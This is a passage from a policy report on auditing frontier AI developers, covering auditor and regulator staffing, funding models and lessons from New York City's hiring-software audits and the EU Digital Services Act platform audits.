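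*Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues against waiting, on the grounds that the 2028 start gives auditors time to prepare, the law itself will encourage firms to develop expertise, and checking a developer against its own framework is a fairly modest job. This is persuasive for compliance audits, because an accounting firm could hire a few machine-learning specialists within a year. It is less persuasive for adequacy assessments, which depend on methods nobody has agreed on.

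Malackowski and Malackowski also expect a profession to form, as they say one did after the US Securities Acts of 1933 and 1934. But New York had licensed public accountants since 1896, so Congress already had a profession to draw on.

### Delays in the European Union

The EU AI Act relies on technical standards that European standards bodies were supposed to finish in 2025. They missed the deadline, and the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

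Delays to the official standards increase demand for notified bodies and make their work harder. A company that sells certain biometric systems can assess them itself if it fully applies the official standards. If those standards don't exist yet, it has to use a notified body, which then has no official standard to assess the system against. The postponement gives organisations more time to seek designation but less reason to hire staff now, since few companies will need certificates before late 2027.

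The EU ran short of auditors when its stricter rules for medical devices took effect in May 2021. It had designated only about 20 notified bodies to certify devices under the new rules, compared with more than 50 under the old ones. Manufacturers could not get certificates in time, and in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for older devices to 2027 or 2028. Legislators may also have to extend deadlines for AI audits if they set them without checking how many auditors are available.

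### How many auditors a country needs

Suppose five developers each need two adequacy assessments a year, the minimum for very large developers under the FRONTIER Act. If each assessment takes 15 people eight weeks, the total is 5 × 2 × 15 × 8, or 1,200 staff-weeks a year. If each auditor works 46 weeks a year, the country would need about 26 full-time auditors.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions.

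| Assumption changed | Staff-weeks a year | Full-time auditors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 26 |
| Eight developers instead of five | 1,920 | 42 |
| 12 weeks per report instead of eight | 1,800 | 39 |
| Four reports a year instead of two | 2,400 | 52 |
| Auditors spend 40% of their time on training and new methods | 1,200 | 43 |
| All four changes | 5,760 | 209 |

Eight weeks may well be too short. METR took about seven weeks to review a single argument in one of Anthropic's risk reports.

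The figure of 26 also depends on auditors moving freely between reports. In practice they work in teams, and a team of 15 can finish only two eight-week reports in each half-year. Auditing five developers would therefore take three teams, or 45 people. If all five reports were due in the same eight weeks, it would take five teams, or 75 people. The regulator can avoid that peak by staggering the due dates.

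If auditing each of ten large developers, including the five very large ones, took eight people six weeks a year, compliance audits would add 480 staff-weeks to the total, or about ten auditors.

AVERI's fundraising goal of $13 million for 14 staff over two years works out at about $464,000 per person per year. At that rate, one adequacy report would cost about $1.2 million. These are small sums for an industry that spends billions of dollars. Finding the right specialists is the harder problem. Three teams with two biological weapons experts each would need only six people, but a single developer could hire two of them away in a month.

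Because the numbers are small, a government could employ the assessors itself. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, argues that with roughly five frontier laboratories, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private market from nothing. Government assessment would also concentrate the work in one body whose budget and leadership politicians control.

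### The regulator's own staff

A regulator that licenses auditors and inspects their files needs its own experts to tell a good audit from a bad one. The table shows the estimated yearly work for the same ten developers.

| Task | Assumption | Staff-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the files behind ten adequacy reports | 4 people for 3 weeks each | 120 |
| Repeat part of three assessments | 6 people for 4 weeks each | 72 |
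| Review ten compliance audits and follow up corrections | 2 people for 2 weeks each | 40 |
| Decide six licence applications or renewals | 4 people for 4 weeks each | 96 |
| Read 40 incident reports and 40 quarterly risk summaries | 1 person for 1 week each | 80 |
| Keep a team ready for emergencies | 4 people all year | 184 |
| **Total** | | **592** |

The regulator would need about 13 inspectors. Two support staff and five people to write rules and handle legal disputes would bring the total to 20. If inspectors left after two years on average and needed six months of training before they could work alone, the regulator would need 17 inspectors instead of 13.

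IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that a technical employee costs the US government about $350,000 a year, including overheads. Twenty people would cost about $9 million with IFP's allowances for contractors, computing and other costs.

#### What governments have now

The US center that tests frontier models recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It works through voluntary agreements with companies, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. According to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), Congress gave NIST, the center's parent agency, $55 million for AI research and measurement last year, and $10 million of that went to the center. At IFP's rates, $10 million pays for about 22 people.

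| Body or plan | Yearly budget |
|---|---|
| US center, from Congress | $10 million |
| US center in fiscal 2026, with a loan from a federal technology fund | About $15 million |
| IFP's minimum for a useful center | $26 million |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's estimate for doing everything the administration has asked of it | $84 million |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million |

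The UK figure comes from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report that puts the US budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff. IFP calculates that the United States would need to spend $850 million a year to match the UK's spending as a share of the total government budget.

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a larger US center with its own high-security computing. The center would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up.

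The European Commission planned for more than 140 staff when it set up its AI Office in 2024, but many of them promote AI research and industry rather than supervise frontier models.

The US center has problems besides money. It hired and lost a director within days in April, and the replacement resigned a few months later. It has also stopped publishing its research. According to ABC News, officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which critics fear could let politicians change or suppress findings. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. Supporters of closer ties think they could bring the center more influence and funding, but it would be a poor check on private auditors if it could not publish unwelcome results.

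### Fees, levies and taxes

The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary many duties but very little money to carry them out. Under the July U.S. House text, large developers would pay fees, but only enough to cover the cost of handling their yearly disclosure statements. The bill provides no money for licensing IVOs, reading their reports or preparing emergency orders. Congress would have to fund that work separately each year.

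Suppose the regulator needs $9 million a year and the ten covered developers together spend $100 billion a year on AI. Alder spends $10 billion of that and Birch spends $1.3 billion.

| | Equal registration fee | Levy on AI spending | General taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder pays | $900,000 | $900,000 | No special charge |
| Birch pays | $900,000 | About $120,000 | No special charge |
| Main weakness | Heavy for small developers | A few companies provide the whole budget | Congress can cut it every year |

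An equal fee is simple, but it would take 1.5% of Birch's yearly sales. Taxpayers could cover the whole budget for about six cents each, but they would be paying to supervise some of the richest companies in the world.

A levy seems best, and regulators should base it on AI spending rather than profit because many AI developers lose money. The EU charges very large online platforms a supervisory fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income, so a platform that makes no profit pays nothing.

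The main objection to a levy is that a regulator might be lenient with the companies that fund it. This risk is smaller if the law fixes the amount and no developer can withdraw. But a levy does not protect a regulator from politicians. Public companies and brokers fund the PCAOB, but the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its budget every year and could cut it. Congress could fix a minimum budget for five years at a time.

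Fines are a worse source of funding. Under SB 315, penalties go into a special fund connected with the Attorney General's office, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. If every developer complied, that fund would get nothing from the Act, but officials would still have to read the audits. A regulator funded by fines would also have a reason to find breaches.

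Private donations are another option. IFP supports a bill that would create a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could help pay for NIST's work. Donations may suit fellowships and research partnerships, but a regulator should not depend on gifts from the companies it regulates.

### When there are too few auditors

#### Models that ship unchecked

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that the US center evaluate frontier models before release. Khan points out that the center could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. The requirement's strength would therefore depend on whether the center had enough staff to finish evaluations on time.

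Suppose the center has three teams, each evaluation takes four weeks, and the deadline is 30 days. If five developers submit models in the same week, the teams finish three evaluations on time and the other two models ship unchecked. Developers that want to avoid scrutiny could submit their models when the center is busiest.

Making developers wait for the result would prevent this, but the government's own delay could then cost Alder $5 million a day. A compromise is to let the center extend the deadline once, by 30 days, for models that seem most dangerous, and to publish the name of any model released without a finished evaluation.

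#### Shallow audits

An auditor with too much work can also do less on each audit. If Heron sent five people for three weeks instead of 15 for eight, the audit would get one-eighth of the staff time. In the earlier example, a sample of 150 release decisions had a 5% chance of missing every breach at a company where 2% of decisions broke the rules. With a sample one-eighth that size, or 19 decisions, the chance rises to 68%.

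Neither SB 315 nor the FRONTIER Act sets a minimum amount of work for an audit. The regulator should at least require every report to state how many staff-weeks the audit took, so readers can spot one that took 15 staff-weeks but looks like one that took 120.

#### One dominant auditor

Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers would have to retain an IVO within a year of the licensing of the first IVO "with capacity to accept an engagement". On a literal reading, licensing an IVO that could take on only one developer would start the one-year period for all five.

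Suppose Plover gets the first licence and can assess two developers. If nobody else qualifies within the year, the other three developers will be breaking the law because they have nobody to hire. Prosecutors would probably not sue, but Plover could charge almost any price, and the Under Secretary would hesitate to revoke its licence. Developers' deadlines would still apply if Plover lost its licence. Any flaw in Plover's biology test would also affect every model it assessed.

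A government institute could assess the other three developers, but it would need two teams totaling 30 people. The US center's $10 million would not cover that, even if the center stopped all its other work. Congress should therefore fund the institute before the duty begins, or phase in the duty as IVOs gain capacity, starting with the developers that spend the most on AI.

### The yearly market report

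The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to warn Congress about shortages in a yearly report on the IVO market. The first report would be due a year after the bill became law, which is probably too early to be useful. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027 and the Under Secretary issued the first licence in late May 2028, as in the earlier example, it would describe a market with no licensed IVOs. The GAO could still count applicants and explain what was delaying them.

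The report would not cover compliance auditors, though more developers would need them. Congress should include them, and ask for figures that reveal a shortage early:

- the staff-weeks available for each kind of risk
- the time developers wait for an auditor
- the share of auditors who left to work for a developer
- the number of developers that depend on the largest IVO

The bill does not trigger any automatic response if the report finds a shortage. Congress could require the Under Secretary to offer provisional licences whenever capacity falls below 120% of the expected work.

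### Smaller developers

The audit fee is probably not a serious obstacle for start-ups that are about to become frontier developers, though Khan warns that audits and evaluations could act as a "tollbooth" for them. At AVERI's cost per person, a compliance audit by eight people over six weeks would cost about $500,000. The smallest developer that would need one under the FRONTIER Act has about $17 million in yearly sales and $333 million in yearly AI spending. The fee would be 3% of its sales but only 0.15% of its AI spending. Its staff would also have to find records and answer questions, which could cost another $500,000.

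Finding an auditor may be harder than paying for one. A developer that grows past the threshold would have 90 days to hire an auditor, and larger companies might already have booked every good firm. If a large developer offered an experienced audit firm twice the usual fee to keep a team available all year, a newly covered developer might have to settle for a firm with no experience of frontier models. A regulator that assigns auditors could prevent this by reserving some of their time for newly covered developers.

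## How audit laws already in force have worked

Illinois audits do not start until 2028, but two other audit laws already have results. New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since 2023, and the European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. Neither law deals with catastrophic risk, but many of their problems could recur in audits of frontier AI.

### New York's hiring software law

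Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the software.

The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios. If the software recommends 50% of men and 40% of women for interview, the ratio for women is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. US officials often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

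#### Who is covered

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for the audits and notices, much as a job applicant might. The students found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

These figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because outsiders don't know which employers use covered software. If 20 of the 391 used it, 90% of those published an audit, but if 200 used it, only 9% did. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing audit could mean either that the employer broke the law or that it had nothing to audit.

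Employers also have a lot of discretion to decide that the law doesn't apply to them, and they don't have to file their reasons with anyone. Under the city's rules, software is covered only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose a company receives 5,000 applications, the software ranks them, and recruiters read the top 200. The company could argue that its recruiters make the decisions, although they never see the other 4,800 applications.

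This freedom may also explain why nearly all the audits the students found had ratios above 0.8. An employer with a bad result could stop using the software, or decide that the law never covered it, and publish nothing.

Frontier developers will have less room than employers to decide whether the law covers them, because the Illinois thresholds are numerical and few companies come near them. But each developer adds up its own training computation, and one just below the threshold does not have to show its calculation. The regulator should require a signed calculation from any company that trains a model with more than half the threshold amount. Employers' discretion over which software counts is more like a developer's discretion over which models count, such as a retrained model or one that only its own staff use.

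#### What the auditor measures

The New York law has no pass mark. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software, though it may face a claim under ordinary discrimination law. The auditor can also calculate a good ratio from bad results. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's official example appears to merge data from different jobs and even different employers. Suppose an auditor does that for two kinds of job:

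| | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 480 of 800 (60%) | 400 of 500 (80%) | 0.75 |
| Office jobs | 20 of 200 (10%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 0.5 |
| Both together | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 1.0 |

Women are less likely than men to get either kind of job, but the combined ratio is perfect because more of them applied for the warehouse jobs, which are easier to get.

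The same thing could happen in an audit of Alder's weapons filter. If the filter blocked all 9,900 dangerous test requests sent to the public product and none of the 100 sent to a preview for business partners, Heron could truthfully report that it blocked 99% of the requests. Anyone who wanted help with a weapon would use the preview. Auditors should report results separately for each model and each way of accessing it.

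Missing data is another weakness, because many applicants do not state their race or sex. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for the audit firm Eticas.ai, report that data reliability and the choice of metrics were among the problems they met while building software for these audits (*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, 2025). Their work means they know the practical difficulties, but they also have a product to sell.

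The law requires auditors to be independent but does not require anyone to accredit them. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules also largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two honest auditors could therefore reach different results on the same software. Illinois has the same gap, and its auditors will have to judge questions much harder than calculating a ratio.

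#### What the city did about it

Employers publish the audits on their own websites and the law creates no central list, so it took 155 students to find 18 of them. A state could cheaply avoid this problem by putting every frontier audit summary on one official page, along with a list of the developers required to provide one.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law, Local Law 144. In December 2025, State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit that called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches that the department had missed, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. The department had found one, or about 6%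 of the breaches if all 17 were real.

The department relied heavily on complaints, but applicants often do not know that software rejected them. Those who wanted to complain had trouble reaching the department. The city's 311 helpline mishandled 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made about hiring software, according to Employsome. The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city has promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

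This failure could easily recur under California's register, which also relies on complaints, because the public is even less likely to notice a skipped weapons test than an applicant is to notice biased software. The Comptroller tested the regulator by repeating part of its work, a method worth copying. Illinois's Auditor General could do the same with a few frontier audits each year.

### The EU's platform audits

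Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online services, requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company meets dozens of duties, from handling complaints to assessing "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The European Commission enforces the rules and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

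Coverage is much clearer than in New York, because the Commission publishes a list of the services it has designated. By December 2025, 23 of the 25 services due to publish a report had done so, and anyone could see that Temu and the pornography site XNXX had not. Illinois could get the same benefit by publishing the names of covered developers.

#### Who audited and what they concluded

Three large accounting firms did most of the first 19 audits. EY did about half, Deloitte four and KPMG three, according to *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026). The social network X chose FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia chose Holistic AI, a smaller specialist firm.

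The results come mostly from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG sells these audits, so it has an interest in showing that they work.

| | Reports published in late 2024 | Reports published in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reports | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall | 84% | 83% |
| Opinions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
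| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Most overall opinions were negative because a platform can fail overall by breaking a single duty. In the second round, 19 services got a negative overall opinion, one got a positive opinion, and another got a positive opinion with comments. Facebook and Instagram got no overall opinion.

The share of negative opinions on individual duties fell from 11% to 6%, which may reflect better compliance, more lenient auditors or inconsistent counting. Zornetta counted only 39 negative findings among roughly 1,200 conclusions, or 3%, in the same first-round reports. Most auditors did not include a table of results by duty until the second year, so readers of the first reports had to build their own.

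Audit results can be unstable from one round to the next. In the first round, Wikipedia complied with all 77 duties that applied to it. In the second, with the same auditor, it had the highest share of negative opinions of any service. This may be partly because the auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG counted that opinion once for every duty in the article. Frontier AI auditors should use the same list of duties and the same table format from the first year.

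#### Companies that help write the test

The Commission leaves much of the method to auditors and lets platforms supply their own benchmarks for compliance. Zornetta found that most auditors relied heavily on the platforms' own processes and documents, with little sign of independent testing. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how eight platforms were audited on a rule about paid posts by influencers and found that all eight passed, even though the auditors had understood the rule differently.

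This problem would be worse for frontier AI, because a frontier developer would supply the benchmarks and also write most of the promises being audited. Platforms supply benchmarks for duties that legislators wrote.

In the second round, 43% of services received a negative opinion on the duty to notify people promptly of decisions about content they had reported. Only 5% received one on the duty to identify systemic risks, and 9% on the duty to reduce them. An auditor can check the date of a notification, but has to judge whether a platform has reduced the risks to children. An auditor also risks less by telling a client that its notifications are late than by telling it that its product is dangerous.

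#### When auditors declined to conclude

Zornetta found that auditors in the first round gave no verdict on 110 of about 1,300 duties (8%). They gave none in 53 cases because the Commission was already investigating, and in 57 because they lacked evidence. Booking.com accounted for 30 of those 57.

In the second round, auditors gave no opinion in 18% of cases on whether platforms had properly identified systemic risks, and in 24% of cases on researchers' access to public data. They mostly cited Commission investigations as the reason. The public therefore got no independent opinion on some of the most contested questions.

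FTI gave negative opinions on X in areas under investigation, so an auditor can give an opinion while an investigation is open. Auditors can argue that doing so might prejudice the investigation or contradict the regulator, but Illinois should not let an auditor withhold an opinion on model C because the Attorney General has opened a case. If publication would harm the case, the auditor could give its opinion to the state in confidence.

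#### Auditors compared with the Commission

The table compares Zornetta's counts for the first audits with the Commission's action against the same companies. A preliminary finding is a formal accusation that the company can still answer.

| Service | First-round audit | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| X | Failed nine duties, but passed on researchers' access to public data | Fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly over that access |
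| AliExpress | No duty failed; 19 left open because of an investigation | Fined AliExpress €550 million in 2026 |
| Facebook and Instagram | No duty failed; 14 left open for each | Preliminary findings in October 2025 on reporting illegal content, appeals and researchers' access |
| TikTok | No duty failed; six left open | Preliminary findings on its advertising archive in May 2025, which led to binding commitments |

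By October 2025 the Commission had made preliminary findings against four platforms over researchers' access to data, according to a statement in EU Reporter (2025). In the second round of audits, no service got a negative opinion on any part of the Digital Services Act article that covers this access. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* describes the commitments TikTok made in December 2025, and the European Commission (2026) announced another preliminary finding against the company in November.

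The Commission could not have relied on the audits to find these problems, though the comparison is not entirely fair to the auditors. They examined a fixed period, while the Commission could take years, and some of its preliminary findings may turn out to be wrong. The auditors also gave no opinion on many of the disputed duties.

#### A critical auditor loses its client

X hired a different auditor after FTI's critical first audit report, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (2025). The new auditor gave no negative opinion on any individual duty, but its overall opinion was negative because of the Commission's investigations. The Commission fined X within weeks of the publication of the second round of audits.

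X may have had other reasons to change auditors, and it may have fixed some of the nine failures. Of the original 19 platforms, only AliExpress also changed auditors, and two cases are too few to show a pattern. But Heron fears being replaced for strictness in the earlier example, and random assignment prevented such replacements in Gujarat. The DSA bars an auditor from selling a platform other services in the year before an audit and limits an auditor to ten years with one platform, but the platform can still replace a strict auditor after one year. A regulator should at least require the company to publish its reasons and let the outgoing auditor respond.

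#### What happens after a bad opinion

The DSA's follow-up rules are better than those in Illinois. Under Article 37, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, an auditor whose opinion is not fully positive must recommend specific measures and a time frame. The platform then has a month to adopt them in a written plan or explain why it will not, whereas the Illinois rules would not require Alder to answer Heron at all.

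In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) reviewed the third round of reports as platforms were publishing them. Pornhub had again declined to check the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The public could read this finding, but only the Commission can make Pornhub change.

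The Commission has been slow. By January 2026, its 58 requests to companies for information had led to 15 investigations and one fine, according to KPMG. An American regulator with 20 staff could be even slower, though it would have far fewer companies to oversee.

#### ChatGPT joins the list

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, so the audit requirement in Article 37 of the DSA now applies to a frontier developer. According to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), the audits will cover ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU.

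OpenAI's first DSA audit will probably be due around the end of 2027, shortly before its first audit in Illinois. The DSA auditor could examine how ChatGPT's search handles illegal content or questions about self-harm, but would have no reason to examine unreleased models or the security of model weights. OpenAI should not be able to present a good DSA audit opinion as evidence that it follows its safety framework.

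### Signs that a regime is working

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York's law as one that seems to have been too narrow to change what employers do.

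Outsiders can look for signs of each failure. They can sort adverse opinions by subject to see whether auditors are missing the main causes of risk. They can look for neglected harms by checking whether the causes of serious incidents were within the scope of the last audit. If three incidents in a row began in systems that no auditor had to examine, the scope is wrong, however good the audits were. Findings that stay open for years and auditors who lose clients after criticising them suggest that the regime protects companies.

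The table gives some measures for a regime with about ten developers. No single measure is proof, because most also have an innocent explanation.

| What to count | Worrying result | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Covered developers with a published report | Two are missing and the regulator has done nothing | They qualified only recently |
| Adverse opinions by subject | Many on paperwork, none on weapons tests or security | Developers take more care over dangerous work |
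| Duties on which auditors gave no opinion | More than 10%, mostly the important ones | New duties for which few records exist yet |
| Findings fixed by the agreed date | The same finding appears two years running | The correction needed a new system |
| Auditors replaced within a year | More often after adverse opinions than after clean ones | The auditor's term had ended |
| Auditors sanctioned | None in five years, although inspectors found bad audits | The mistakes were minor and auditors corrected them |
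| Incidents that a recent audit should have predicted | More than one for the same auditor | The weakness arose after the audit |

Under SB 315, outsiders will be able to count adverse opinions and repeated findings in the published reports, unless redactions hide them. The state would have to publish the rest.

There are so few developers that one bad year at one company moves every percentage by ten points, so tracking each finding by name for several years is better than comparing averages. The regulator should also not turn these numbers into targets. If it rewarded auditors for adverse opinions, Heron could earn the reward by reporting 40 late signatures while overlooking a missing weapons test.

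### What a run of clean reports means

If five developers each get a clean audit report three years in a row, the developers may be careful, or the auditors may be missing almost everything. The reports alone may not be enough to tell which.

| | Careful developers, strong auditors | Careless developers, weak auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a developer commits a serious breach in a year | 5% | 40% |
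| Chance that the auditor finds it | 80% | 10% |
| Expected share of adverse reports | 4% | 4% |
| Chance of 15 clean reports in a row | 54% | 54% |
| Chance that a clean report conceals a breach | 1% | 38% |

In both cases auditors would report a breach in 4% of audits (0.05 × 0.8 and 0.4 × 0.1), so more years of clean reports would not help distinguish them. A developer's claim to have passed every audit is therefore weak evidence of compliance until someone has measured what share of breaches auditors find.

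Repeating some audits is the most direct way to measure that. Suppose a second team, which finds 80% of breaches, audits five of the 15 cases again. If the developers are careful and the first auditors strong, the second team has only a 4% chance of finding anything. If the developers are careless and the first auditors weak, the chance is 83%. Five repeats would not fully settle the matter, but they would provide far more information than another five clean first audits. At about $500,000 each, they would cost $2.5 million.

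The second team should not know what the first team concluded, and it should start from different records so that it does not miss the same breaches.

A cheaper method is to plant breaches. With the agreement of one senior manager at Alder, the regulator could add ten fictitious release decisions to the company's records, each with a missing or late test, and count how many Heron reports. A strong auditor would find about eight and a weak one about one. The regulator would have to tell Heron about the planted breaches before Heron signed its report, so that no false finding reached the public. This method would measure only how well Heron reads records, because nobody can safely plant a real weakness in a model that people are using.

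Reports from people other than the auditors can also distinguish between the two explanations. Clean audits are more convincing if employees know how to report problems and have reported none, or if outside researchers with access to the models have found only minor weaknesses. In New York, few complaints would have been weak evidence of compliance while the helpline was mishandling most of the calls.
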